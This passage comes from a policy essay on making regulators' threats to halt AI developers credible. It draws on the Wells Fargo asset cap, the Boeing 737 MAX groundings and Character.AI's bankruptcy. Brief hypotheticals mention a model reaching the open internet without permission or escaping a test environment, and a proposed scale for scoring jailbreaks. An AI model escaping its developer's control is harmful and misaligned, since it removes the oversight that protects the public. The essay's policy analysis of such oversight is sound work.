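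The example assumes that attackers can't switch either. If half of the danger would move to competitors' models, blocking the capability averts only $80 million in harm and is no longer worthwhile. The regulator would need to make every developer block it. This is a strong reason to apply misuse rules to the whole industry and to reserve orders against single companies for their own faults.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

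On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after widespread abuses of its customers. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. It also agreed to replace four directors, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). The cap was $1.95 trillion in assets, according to Axios' *Fed temporarily lifts Wells Fargo's growth restrictions* (2020).

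Wells Fargo's executives expected to satisfy the conditions by the end of 2018, but it took until 3 June 2025. By mid-2020 the cap had cost the bank an estimated $4 billion in profits, according to Banking Dive, assuming it would otherwise have grown as fast as the industry. Other large banks' assets rose by between 18.5% and 141.8% while Wells Fargo's barely changed (*Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*). Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, put the bank's loss at 2.2% of all bank deposits (InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*).

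Closing Wells Fargo would have been unthinkable, but the Federal Reserve's asset cap was easy to believe because it took nothing from existing customers. The cap also cost the bank more each year without any further decision by the Federal Reserve, whereas a company can pay a fine once and forget about it.

The Federal Reserve did loosen the cap when the public needed the bank to grow. In April 2020 Wells Fargo announced that the cap had forced it to stop at $10 billion of applications for pandemic loans to small businesses (Price). Three days later the Federal Reserve exempted those loans and required the bank to transfer the benefits from them to the Treasury or to nonprofits that support small businesses (Federal Reserve (2020)). The exception was narrow, and the cap otherwise stayed in place for another five years.

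The Federal Reserve removed Wells Fargo's asset cap after outside reviewers and its own staff assessed the bank's management (Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025)). House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) published a letter asking the agency to reverse the decision or produce the evidence for it. The remaining parts of the 2018 action ended in March 2026 (Federal Reserve).

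A similar cap would hurt an AI developer sooner. If Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 18.5%, as the slowest of its large competitors did, the cap left it about 16% smaller after seven years than it would have been. A developer that would otherwise double its computing power every year would be at half its potential size after one year. But it is hard to choose what to cap. A limit on customers would not restrict research, and a limit on computing power would become weaker as engineers learned to train better models with the same machines. A bank's assets are also a fair measure of how much harm it can do, whereas a developer's greatest danger could come from a few unreleased models.

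### Boeing's grounded aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has twice restricted Boeing, a company the country could hardly do without. Boeing is one of only two large makers of passenger jets in the world. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and kept it out of service for 20 months.

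The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, and its chief executive lost his job over it. It also hurt the public, because airlines cancelled flights and could not easily buy from Airbus, the only real alternative, which had years of orders waiting. The FAA kept the aircraft on the ground despite this harm, even after the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, estimated in January 2020 that Boeing's troubles could take half a percentage point off American economic growth that year.

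This is good evidence that a regulator can stop a central company's main product. But the FAA acted only after hundreds of people had died and China, the European Union and others had grounded the aircraft. By then passengers were afraid to fly in it, so letting it keep flying may have been politically harder than stopping it. An AI regulator that wanted to prevent the first disaster would have no earlier deaths, foreign bans or public fear to support its decision.

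The FAA imposed the second restriction at an earlier stage, after an accident in which nobody died. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and let them return after inspections later that month, but it barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX jets a month. Boeing stayed below that rate for more than a year, partly because of a strike and its own quality problems, so the cap often had no direct effect. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

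The FAA's limit on Boeing, like the cap on Wells Fargo, let existing customers keep what they had but required the company to get the regulator's consent to expand. The FAA could also check Boeing's work by looking for missing bolts, which is far easier than judging whether an AI model is safe.

### A company that fails while its service continues

Character.AI, an AI companion service once valued at more than $1 billion, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of its former value. The sale still needs court approval. The company promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service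 will keep running.

If a regulator could force the sale of a dangerous developer to a better-run owner, it could ruin the shareholders without cutting off the hospitals and banks that use the developer's systems. This would harm the public far less than a shutdown, so the threat would be easier to believe.

The case is only a partial precedent, because creditors rather than a regulator drove the process. A leading developer also spends far more on computers, so it would need a buyer or lender with billions of dollars immediately available. The most likely buyers would be its competitors or the cloud companies, which would leave fewer substitutes the next time a developer faced shutdown. If the model were dangerous, it would still be dangerous under a new owner.

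Customers' data would also complicate a quick sale. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company has since excluded the accounts and data of users under 18 from the transfer, but adults' data will go to the buyer. A sale would raise harder questions if the developer held companies' secrets and government records.

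### Making the threat easier to believe

One proposal is to specify in advance what would trigger a halt. A rule might require a developer to stop a training run whenever a model reaches the open internet without permission, and to resume only after outside experts approve the repair. The company would know what to avoid, and the halt would not depend on an official having the courage to order it.

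Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks could be the basis for another such rule. It measures how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By the company's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure because other models could do the same things. Under that rule, the June order might never have happened.

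Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and companies that write the trigger have a reason to set it high. Fixed rules also become outdated quickly in a field where a model can gain an unexpected ability between one release and the next. A sensible law would probably combine a few automatic triggers with a general power to stop other serious dangers, though threats to use the general power would still be hard to believe.

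Graduated limits are more promising, because the regulator can begin with something it is plainly willing to do. It might first block one capability, then restrict a model to vetted customers, then freeze the company's growth and finally stop its training. It would take the next step each time the company refused to cooperate. But a company can operate under a mild limit for years, as Wells Fargo did, while the underlying danger remains.

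Regulators could also reduce the harm from a full stop by preparing for one. They might require hospitals, banks and government agencies to test a second supplier every year, and require developers to keep an older model ready. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, which was one reason the stop did so little damage. Most of the cost would fall on customers, who would pay for a backup they might never use. The backups would be useless against a fault shared by older models and competitors' models, and a second supplier could help only if it had enough computers.

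Job security for regulators would help when the White House opposes a shutdown. Commissioners could serve fixed terms, and the law could require any politician who overruled them to do so publicly and for a limited time, as Canada's parliament did over the isotope reactor. But the decision to order a shutdown that threatened the whole economy would be as much political as technical, and voters might reasonably want an elected official to make it. An independent commission might also have moved more slowly than the Commerce Department did in June.

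Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. That support is valuable, but it requires little of Anthropic until such a process rules against the company.

### Liability and disclosure

Some people would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause than license them. Under strict liability, a developer would owe damages even if nobody could prove it had been careless. It would then have a reason to find its own faults, and no official would have to predict an accident or risk a career by ordering a developer to stop. Disclosure laws such as California's take a related approach, requiring developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents so that customers, insurers and investors can punish the careless ones.

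Both would probably work better than a shutdown threat for common, moderate harms. A court can decide what a company owes for a faulty medical answer or a leaked file, and closing the developer over either would be far out of proportion to the harm. Liability also lets companies that know more than the regulator decide how to prevent the harm.

Liability works badly for disasters. A developer worth $965 billion could not pay for a catastrophe costing $3 trillion, so its owners would bear less than a third of the loss they risked. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. Victims also have to show which model caused the harm, and if the company goes bankrupt they must compete with its other creditors. Disclosure depends on the company to notice an incident and report it honestly. Even then, a large customer may care more about price than about a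 model escaping from a test environment.

Liability could still make a shutdown threat more believable. A developer facing large damages would have its own reasons to stop when the regulator raised a concern, as reactor owners usually do. The regulator would then have to order a shutdown only if a developer refused.
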